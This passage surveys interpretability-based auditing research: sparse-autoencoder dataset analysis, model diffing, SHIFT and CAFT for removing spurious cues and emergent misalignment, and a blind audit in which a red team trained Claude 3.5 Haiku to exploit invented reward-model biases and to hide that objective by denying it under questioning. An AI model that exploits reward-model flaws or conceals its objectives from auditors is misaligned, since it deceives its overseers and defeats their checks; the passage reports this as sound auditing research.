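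P(i) is the share of texts that contain feature i, and P(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. The researchers keep pairs with high scores but dissimilar descriptions, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

They tested the method by hiding odd texts among 10,000 ordinary ones, including some in Croatian that were full of emojis and others that discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE's candidates included pairs that matched the hidden texts. As a baseline, a language model read the collection in ten batches of 1,000 and could report up to ten pairings per batch. When the odd texts made up 1% of the collection, it reported the baseball pairing in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one.

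This comparison favors the SAE. The researchers judged whether it had succeeded by searching its candidate pairs for keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji", which someone looking for an unknown pattern would not have. They acknowledge that a person must still sort through the candidates.

Their most convincing case involves real training data. Tulu 3 is an open model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B on prompts paired with good replies. In a sample of 10,000 of these pairs, features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the reply. The researchers read the examples and found maths answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this pattern.

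They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had picked up the habit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the base model, never used the sentence. Multi-part problems with a character in them were the most likely to trigger it, and some coding questions did too. The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the training data. A count of repeated phrases might also have found the sentence, but not the kind of prompt that triggers it. The SAE helped them choose which prompts to try, and Tulu 3's responses showed that it had learned the habit.

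The same features can help investigators find examples of a fault they already suspect. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary search by meaning returned a passage about loops, but the SAE returned one that was stuck in a loop. Across six datasets of 10,000 texts each, the SAE generally matched or beat the other search methods, and combining it with the best of them worked better than either alone.

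### Comparing what models write

Comparing the outputs of two models can reveal what a new version does differently, including changes its developers did not intend. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with nine other models, on 1,000 chat prompts. They also ran three two-way comparisons. One compared a fine-tuned model with its original, and the other two compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt telling the model it was being evaluated or deployed.

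In both of their baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash first reads the models' replies to one prompt at a time and lists the differences. In the first baseline, Gemini then summarises the lists in batches and condenses the summaries. In the second, a program groups similar differences into ten clusters and Gemini describes each cluster. Each method produces at most ten hypotheses. The judge then measures how much more often each hypothesised behaviour appears in the target model's replies than in the replies of the other model that shows it most often.

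The average difference per hypothesis was larger for the SAE than for the baselines. The largest difference that each method found for each model gives a more mixed picture, in percentage points:

| Target model | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 46.3 (offers more help) | 17.7 (anticipates needs, offers to refine) | 46.1 (invites further interaction) |
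| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 (uses tables) | 16.6 (adds short summaries) | 34.6 (uses tables) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 (opens with "Of course!" or similar) | 7.6 (uses extended analogies) | 13.1 (opens with friendly remarks) |

On Grok-4, the SAE's lead shrinks from 28.6 points to 0.2 when the baseline clusters the differences instead of summarising them. The SAE found that GPT-OSS-120B often produced garbled characters, which neither baseline reported, but it missed the model's tendency to add "TL;DR" summaries, which the baselines did report.

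The SAE method has a clearer advantage in token use. For the three comparisons with nine other models, it processed 3.5 million tokens, while the baselines processed 25.3 and 27.5 million. It can reuse its record of each reply, but the baselines must reread the replies for every comparison. In the two-way comparisons, it used roughly half as many tokens as the baselines. These counts exclude the compute Goodfire used to train the SAE.

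Jiang and colleagues also tested each method on questions with known answers, asking it to identify a film genre from descriptions or the tone in which a model had rewritten some replies. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to the correct one. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, averaged 0.90 and 0.78. This baseline was at least competitive, though GPT-5 was grading its own answers, which may have raised its scores.

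### A stronger baseline

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues improved the clustering baseline and compared it with the SAE method again. They removed the models' names from the listed differences before clustering, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" would be grouped together. Their clustering method doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, and they discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

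Kempf and colleagues also improved the SAE method. Jiang and colleagues had given the reader only the replies, but "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues included the prompt and raised the limit on the SAE's hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the baseline's output.

They changed the scoring too, because the earlier measure mixed two things. Frequency is how often either model shows the behaviour more strongly than the other. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, it is the model that the hypothesis named. For a judge that compares two replies, the earlier measure amounts to

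difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same score, 0.1, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues reported frequency and accuracy separately and measured both on 500 prompts that neither method had used to form its hypotheses. Three language models also rated how interesting and abstract each hypothesis was.

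The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness across three pairs of models. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them as true of the data they came from.

In the first pair, the researchers compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy trained further on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. Only the language-model method reported that the retrained copy made up facts and gave much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens against the original's 496. The SAE method found more of the financial detail, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies.

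Another pair was two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer one used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to draw tables. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find low-level details and language models to find broader changes in behaviour. Broader descriptions are usually easier to act on when debugging, though some problems, such as garbled characters, are low-level details.

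The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kempf and colleagues compared models only in pairs, where Jiang and colleagues had already found the SAE's hypotheses no more reliable than the baselines'. The SAE's hypotheses were more reliable when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues did not test. Kempf and colleagues also didn't measure token use, so their results don't challenge the finding that the SAE uses fewer tokens. With the stronger baseline, the claim that the SAE finds better differences between two models no longer holds. The second study also changed the scoring and the models, so we can't tell how much of the change in results came from the baseline alone.

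Both studies used language models as judges, and their judgments can be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave opposite verdicts on two replies that both used the phrase "especially for women". They recommend checking important hypotheses by hand.

### A habit that did not show in the text

For the remaining pair, researchers had trained a copy of Gemma 2 9B to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but both reported side effects of the training, such as shorter replies and repeated phrases.

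Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the training had worked, using prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", and then looked at why the habit hadn't surfaced. Only 57 of their 1,000 prompts, which came from a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat, seemed likely to bring out an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 replies to each of the 57 from both the original and the retrained model. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A further test with 513 prompts, chosen from nearly 20,000 as the most likely to show the habit, gave the same result.

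The SAE could not have helped here, because it was applied to Llama's activations on text that didn't contain the assumption. Prompts about clothes might have exposed the habit, but an investigator would have had to suspect the habit already to choose those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the retrained model's internals could plausibly have found the habit, though they did not test one.

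## Finding and deleting a classifier's spurious cue

To fix a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, developers have to find the cue and remove its influence without damaging the rest of the classifier. They can catch some cues by searching the dataset before training, but the studies below start from a model that has already learned one.

### Whether people notice a planted cue

Early tests used image classifiers and feature attribution, which scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction and displays the scores as a heat map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs on pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps reflected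 this when the researchers compared those from 15 methods with two reference maps, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a map that gives all the weight to the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a looser map, which weights the background by the heat map of the same scene without the animal.

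The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model with a planted cue. Most testers noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on mislabelled images more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because of its predictions rather than its heat maps.

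In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a spurious cue when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

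Two hundred people took part, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible cues and told the other group nothing. Besides the predictions, participants saw heat maps, concept scores, influential training images, or no explanation at all. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has to name. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

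| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The other explanations had some effect, since people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4 and everyone else gave it a 3 or lower. But a 3 is neutral, and people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. The warning made no difference for people who had no explanation.

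The heat maps also raised false alarms, highlighting the tag to some degree even when the model ignored it. On images without the tag, which may be all that an unsuspecting user thinks to examine, the concept scores of faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Heat maps and concept scores both struggled with the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to score explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown cues after all.

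### An audit by queries alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra as the tester and showed it only the audited models' predictions. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was conscious. They trained four kinds of model on these facts, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death within six months, and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency at six months, giving eight clean models.

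They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function δ to the model's log-odds, which is the number that the sigmoid function turns into a probability:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

In one copy, δ lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup of patients, such as those over 75 with a particular deficit, so a predicted risk that should have been 50% would be 27%. In another, δ reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The third had a sudden jump of 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. The model did not learn these faults itself, as it would a spurious cue, but a hospital would want an auditor to catch faults like them.

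Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could write code describing invented patients, and a tool ran the code and returned the model's predictions for them. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it asked for problems of exactly these three kinds.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Its three audits of each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. It missed the reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble perceiving space) in a logistic regression. This was the smallest reversal, with an average effect of 0.29 before the sign was flipped, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They point out that the comparison is uneven, because they wrote the script knowing which flaws to look for and gave it a list of established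 risk factors.

Astra's weak point was the number of false leads. It reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that a program could check failed the check. The researchers sorted the failures after seeing this result and found that 63% described something real but smaller than the threshold they had fixed in advance. About 15% of the checkable reports described something they could not find in the model at all. Astra listed more problems for clean models (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). It put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so a user who read only the top item would usually have found it. The top item was less reliable on clean models, where Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits and the first one passed the check in only 6.

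Liu and Yang also asked it to list relationships that a doctor would not expect. Of 601 such relationships in the clean models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. An unexpected pattern in a model may be noise that it learned or a real fact about patients, and distinguishing the two requires new data rather than more queries to the model.

The study also gives some evidence on internal access. Liu and Yang loaded the weights of the two clean neural networks into the tool, and Astra's written-out approximations of those networks improved only from 0.947 to 0.951, where 1 is a perfect match. They didn't repeat this with the flawed models, and doing so would have made little sense because the tool added each flaw outside the network, where reading the weights could not reveal it. Access to the weights therefore added little to descriptions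 of small networks, but the study didn't test whether it helps to find a fault introduced by training.

Querying works well here because each patient is represented by a list of 25 numbers, and the auditor can change one at a time. Text has no such list, so the auditor has to think of a possible cue before testing it. For example, an auditor who suspects that a biography classifier relies on gender can change "she" to "he" and see whether the prediction changes.

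### Deleting a cue with SHIFT

Ordinary remedies for a known spurious cue need examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and sometimes there are none. For example, all the scans of sick patients may come from one hospital and all the scans of healthy ones from another. In training with human feedback, "the behaviour is good" and "the overseer approves of it" may fit the ratings equally well. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for such cases called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

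They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Suppose the training set holds 500 male professors and 500 female nurses. A classifier that looks only at gender, labeling every man a professor and every woman a nurse, gets all 1,000 right. On a test set with 250 biographies each of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, it gets only the male professors and female nurses right, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A classifier that looks only at profession also gets all 1,000 training examples right, so training accuracy can't distinguish the two.

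SHIFT tries to turn the first classifier into the second:

1. Train a classifier on the ambiguous biographies. Marks and colleagues used a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at one of its layers.
2. Find the SAE features that drive its answers. They had SAEs for every layer of the model and estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they switched each feature off.
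3. Have a person read what each of these features responds to and decide whether it has anything to do with the task.
4. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
5. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still switched off, to recover accuracy lost in the previous step.

For the second step, running the model once per feature would take too long, so the researchers approximate. If m is the classifier's error on a biography and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, then

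effect of switching off i ≈ −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ

A feature with strength 2 and a gradient of −0.3 has an estimated effect of 0.6, meaning that removing it would raise the error by about 0.6. The error rarely changes in a straight line, so this experiment used a version that needs more computation, taking the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

The search returned 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words the model became more or less likely to write when that feature was removed. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

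The paper scores each classifier on balanced data by how often its answer matches the profession, how often it matches the gender (ideally 50%), and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups. The last column in the table below follows from the first two scores. Let a be the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The profession score P is (a + b)/2 and the gender score G is (a + 1 − b)/2, so b = P − G + 0.5.

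| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
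| Upper bound, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier misclassified about three in four female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining came within a few points of a classifier trained on the balanced data. The concept bottleneck probe, the only baseline that also did not use balanced labels, classifies each biography from its similarity to a set of named concepts. It removed much of the gender cue, but less than SHIFT did. The researchers also tried SHIFT with the model's individual neurons in place of SAE features, but abandoned this because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

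SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so some information about gender could have survived the ablation. Retraining on data where gender predicts the label perfectly would then have tended to make the classifier use that information again. Instead, its accuracy on the worst group rose by 13 points and the gender score fell slightly, so the ablation seems to have made the cue hard to relearn.

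### Where the separating information comes from

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT needs no labelled data that separates the cue from the label, and that it works even when the cue isn't known in advance. Their results support the first claim in a literal sense. They picked features without the gender labels or the balanced set, and the features people chose by reading them worked as well as those chosen using the balanced labels, with higher accuracy on the worst group (76.0% versus 62.9%).

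The obvious source of the missing information is the person in step 3, who knows that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. But that person judged the features on passages from the Pile, which includes plenty of male nurses and female professors. In an online exchange under the heading *Hard DBIC*, a reader argued that the interpretation step may work mainly because of such passages, in which case SHIFT relies on data that separates gender from profession. One of SHIFT's designers replied that he strongly expected to interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. The published experiment did not check this prediction, though doing so would be easy.

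The second claim has weaker support. The researchers built the ambiguous training set themselves, so they already knew that gender was the cue when they read the features. In the user studies of image classifiers, only people who knew the cue rejected a faulty model. A fair test of SHIFT on an unknown cue would give the 67 features to someone unfamiliar with the dataset, but the original study did not include such a test. That person might well succeed, because a list of features about women is a much plainer hint than a heat map.

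### Cheaper remedies on the same biographies

The comparison most damaging to SHIFT came from an online post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. It deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies, then trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text, without using an SAE or reading any features. At layer 1 of the same small model, the probe scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, both within a point of SHIFT with retraining.

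The margin depends on the layer. At layer 4, which the original experiment used, deletion gave 86.5%, a little below SHIFT without retraining and well below SHIFT with it. Someone with only the ambiguous biographies could not tell that layer 1 was the better choice, because both probes would look nearly perfect on them. Even so, the post's results make it hard to argue that this task needed an SAE. A probe on a different model's embeddings, which represent each word before the model does any processing, scored 92.7% when the gendered words were removed from its training set.

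They also looked at which of SHIFT's 55 ablations produced the improvement. Ten were of embedding features, which can respond only to particular words. Switching off those ten alone gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, most of the way to the full method's 88.5% and 76.0%. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. This suggests that SHIFT was largely an indirect way of deleting gendered words.

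One reader who accepted the criticism argued that the experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended, but not that it beats simpler methods. The first result wasn't guaranteed, because the ablations might have left enough behind for the classifier to relearn the cue. The reader wasn't sure that SHIFT would succeed on subtler cues where word deletion would fail, since it may have worked here only because it amounted to word deletion. The reader thought the results without embedding features were very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. The reader also noted that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody has noticed, while a person has to know about gender before deleting gendered words, and that the scores don't measure this advantage.

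Later work also suggests that the biographies are an easy test. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) examines a different remedy, training on two differently resampled sets of biographies and looking for patterns that hold in both. Words specific to each profession predicted the answer so well that the researchers had to flip a quarter of the training labels to make a classifier likely to rely on gender.

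Where balanced examples exist, collecting a few is another easy remedy. The upper bound in the table shows how well a full balanced set works, and SHIFT with retraining matches it on overall accuracy. None of these experiments measured how many balanced biographies a classifier would need to do as well. The number may be small, given the earlier finding by McKenzie and colleagues that 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved a probe. If so, SHIFT is worth using only where balanced examples are impossible to get, which is the case it was designed for.

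A developer can also erase a linear direction. If u is a direction of length 1 that tracks gender in the activations x, then

x′ = x − (x·u)u

removes whatever the activations contain along u. This takes very little computing, but finding u requires labels that separate gender from profession. Suppose there are only two activations, of which the first tracks gender and the second profession, so that every male professor is (1, 1) and every female nurse is (−1, −1). A probe for gender fitted to those people finds the diagonal, u = (1, 1)/√2, and erasing it turns everyone into (0, 0). The gender cue has gone and so has the profession. With balanced examples the probe finds u = (1, 0) and the erasure leaves the profession intact.

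For this reason Marks and colleagues counted erasure among the methods that need separating data, and did not include it as a baseline. Excluding it seems hasty for gender, because anyone can label general text for gender by its pronouns and fit u there, and SHIFT's own interpretation step also used general text. Comparing this kind of erasure with SHIFT would show how much the SAE adds beyond a well-chosen direction.

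### Ablation as a test of SAEs

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark for comparing SAEs by how well they support the repair. They replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw the top passages for each feature and scored how closely the feature related to gender or to profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also added a second dataset of Amazon reviews, with product categories and ratings.

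Their score measures how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieved:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (upper bound − accuracy before)

The original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Word deletion at the same layer would score about 0.79 with the same starting point and upper bound.

A companion test uses no planted cue. The researchers train one probe for each of several related classes, switch off the features that matter most to one probe, and see whether only that probe gets worse. Both tests separated newer SAE designs from the older standard one, and a single SAE of a newer design performed well where the original experiment had used many. These results are useful to people who build SAEs, but they don't help settle whether an SAE is the right tool. Karvonen and colleagues say they were not trying to improve on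 existing methods for erasing concepts.

The automated versions also lose what made SHIFT interesting, which was that it needed no labels for the spurious cue. In the faster variant of the benchmark, a probe trained on those labels picks the features to ablate. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same method to compare groups of SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that specialised SAEs raised SHIFT's profession accuracy by 1.7%, but the features were chosen with the balanced set instead of human judgement. Its scores for ordinary SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got from human judgement, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels.

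*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to reduce the computation needed for step 2. Yin and colleagues record the features' strengths in one pass through the model, without computing gradients, then fit a regression from features to labels with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. On a task where the test data differs from the training data, they report accuracy comparable to existing methods with substantially less computation. The regression finds features that predict the label, but it doesn't test whether the classifier uses them, as switching them off would. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a proxy for the model's real computation and does not measure individual causal effects.

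### When the cue and the signal share a feature

Ablation can repair a classifier only if the unwanted concept has features of its own. *FIND* (2020) shows what happens otherwise. Ordinary people looked at word clouds for the 30 features of a small text classifier and decided which to disable. On biographies they disabled about 11 of the 30, although some features responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which mix gender and profession. On two datasets for detecting abusive language, they disabled 12 on average, and gender bias went up.

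The researchers found that many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. They asked one person to apply a "brutal" policy of disabling every feature that involved gendered words, even those that also detected abuse. This removed 18 of 30 features and reduced the bias on nearly every measure. SAE features should mix concepts less, because SAE dictionaries are far larger and training pushes each feature towards a single concept, but some still do.

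*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) ablated SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, a far larger model than the one in the SHIFT experiment, to remove its stereotypes about who does which job. Well-chosen ablations reduced bias overall and left the model able to recognise demographic groups, but the results varied by profession. Removing the features with the most influence on gender bias barely changed most occupations and modestly reduced the bias for cooks, chief executives and supervisors. Removing the features for race reduced bias in some professions and increased it in others. The paper concludes that the model stores these associations separately for each profession rather than as one general stereotype. If so, no single set of features represents the cue, and a repair that works for professors and nurses may have no effect on the bias for plumbers, or may make it worse.

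### Ablation during further training

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the cue. Casademunt et al. (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, moved the ablation into training to keep a language model from learning to rely on the cue. They tested this on two tasks where more than one rule fits all the training data. On a gender-bias task, where the model should choose a pronoun that fits the grammar, the method removed the spurious correlation completely. On a task that pairs two multiple-choice questions, where the model should answer one and ignore the other, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

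The full paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, calls the method CAFT. A researcher identifies directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, a linear projection like the erasure formula above removes those directions every time the model runs. The model can still lower its training error, but not by using the removed concepts. CAFT leaves the training data unchanged, which helps when nobody can write examples that specify the right behaviour.

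The hardest test used models trained on insecure code, which can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* compares two sources of directions for the repair, an SAE and principal component analysis. Principal component analysis is an old statistical method that finds the directions along which activations vary most, and it needs no labels and little computing. Both sources reduced the misbehaviour, but principal components did better on both models, cutting it by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral Small 24B.

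To check whether the ablation merely stopped the models from learning much, the researchers trained other copies on fewer examples of insecure code. Among models that wrote equally vulnerable code, those trained with CAFT misbehaved much less. Ablating directions that a researcher had read and chosen also worked better than ablating random ones or the strongest ones. Reading the models' internals therefore helped here, even though the SAE was the weaker way of doing it.

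This result supports internal access better than the biographies did, because deleting a list of words from insecure code would not produce a model that still writes such code but otherwise behaves well. The method depends on a person recognising the unwanted concept among the candidate directions. The obvious alternative is to add training examples that show the intended behaviour, but CAFT is meant for cases where that is not practical.

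## A blind audit by four human teams

In 2025 Anthropic ran an audit in which four teams examined the same language model. The teams were told only that it might have concerning behaviours, and they had a few days to find out what was wrong and why. In the repair experiments, by contrast, the researchers usually knew the fault before they started.

When auditors report that a real model is sound, nobody can tell whether they are right or have missed something. Their work can be checked if the fault is planted deliberately. One group, the red team, trains a fault into a model and keeps the details secret. Other groups, the blue teams, investigate the model, and the red team marks their reports. This is less realistic than auditing a real model, because the training that plants a fault can leave traces that a natural fault would not.

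### How the red team planted the fault

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that users don't want.

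In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately produced this fault in a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, favouring Python code with camelCase variable names, and marking down answers that tell the user to see a doctor. They wanted the model to acquire the general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, not just 52 separate habits. They say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including some that did not occur in training, and they call the objective hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

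The training had three stages:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered the 52 biases. The red team trained Haiku on them. On multiple-choice questions about this fictional world, the average probability it gave to the right answer was 90%, against 42% for the ordinary Haiku.
2. The red team trained the model on about 74,000 conversations whose answers exploited 47 of the biases wherever possible. They held back the other five and removed conversations in which those could have applied.
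3. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for exploiting the 47 biases and heavily penalising any answer that mentioned reward-model biases.

The five held-out biases show whether the model learned the general objective. The table gives the share of answers that exploited a bias, counting only answers where that bias could have applied.

| Stage | The 47 trained biases | The 5 held-out biases |
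|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the conversations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The starting rates are above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate. Training on documents about the biases did not make the model exploit them, but after it was trained to exploit 47 of them, it also began to exploit the five it had only seen described. When the red team skipped the documents and kept the other stages, the exploitation rate for those five rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the original 28-point rise depends on the documents.

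The red team then had to hide the objective, because Haiku gave it away under light questioning. After the second stage, Haiku mentioned reward-model biases in 23% of its answers to a question about its variable names. One of the 47 biases already held that reward models punish answers that blame a behaviour on flawed training. In the third stage, the red team also had another model write questions that drew out confessions, and trained Haiku not to confess. On new questions of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%. The red team stopped after 100 training steps because further training made the answers less coherent.

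### What each team had and what it did

The audit began with about a day of open investigation. The red team would then name one odd behaviour and ask for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. They chose a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. It was one of the held-out biases, so the example conversations did not demonstrate it. To pass, a team had to attribute the habit to known reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases (at least 47).

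Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample contained 4.5 million sequences of general text with some of the invented documents mixed in, about 70,000 of the example conversations, and about 10,000 from the reinforcement stage. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

| Team | Access | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Result |
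|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone SAE researcher | Weights, data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the documents |
| Larger SAE team | Weights, data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Found the documents |
| Team without SAEs | Weights, data | 6 | 10 | Found the documents |
| Outside team | Prompts only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Failed |

Timing stopped when a team discovered the documents about reward models. After that, the team could easily get the full list by searching the data or asking the model what it had learned about the study.

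The lone researcher worked in New York and finished before most of his colleagues in California were awake. He wrote the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", ran the model on it, and inspected the SAE features that were active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, he found one that activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases. He would have found it much sooner at the word "behaviors". Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with SAEs, but after he finished they put him and anyone who had seen his solution on one team and everybody else on another.

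The larger SAE team started by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviours. They found a feature that was active when an answer changed course abruptly, for example to recommend a film, and looked at other features with similar directions. One of those led them to conversations containing private planning notes. The red team had meant to delete these notes from the training data but had missed them in 44 of about 70,000 cases. The SAE team used the format of the notes to prefill answers and found more odd behaviours. They then ran the model on a list of everything they had found, and the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

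The team without SAEs found the documents by searching the general text for the names of two invented people they had noticed in a conversation. One of the names, Carlos Mendoza, appeared in a document as a different person. The model that wrote the documents had reused a few names, so this route depended on an accident of the set-up. At about the same time, the team had prefilled answers with an opening in which the model appeared to plan in private, sampled hundreds of continuations, and seen mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. Their discussions show that they were about to search the data for those terms, which would also have worked. They had access to the weights throughout but never examined the model's internals.

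The outside team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but they could not rule out that its developers had trained each odd habit directly. Seeing the training data would have let them rule this out, because it looked like normal chat and did not demonstrate all the habits. The task was possible with prompts alone, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail if someone asked about it by name, but the team first had to learn that the study existed.

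### Searching the training data

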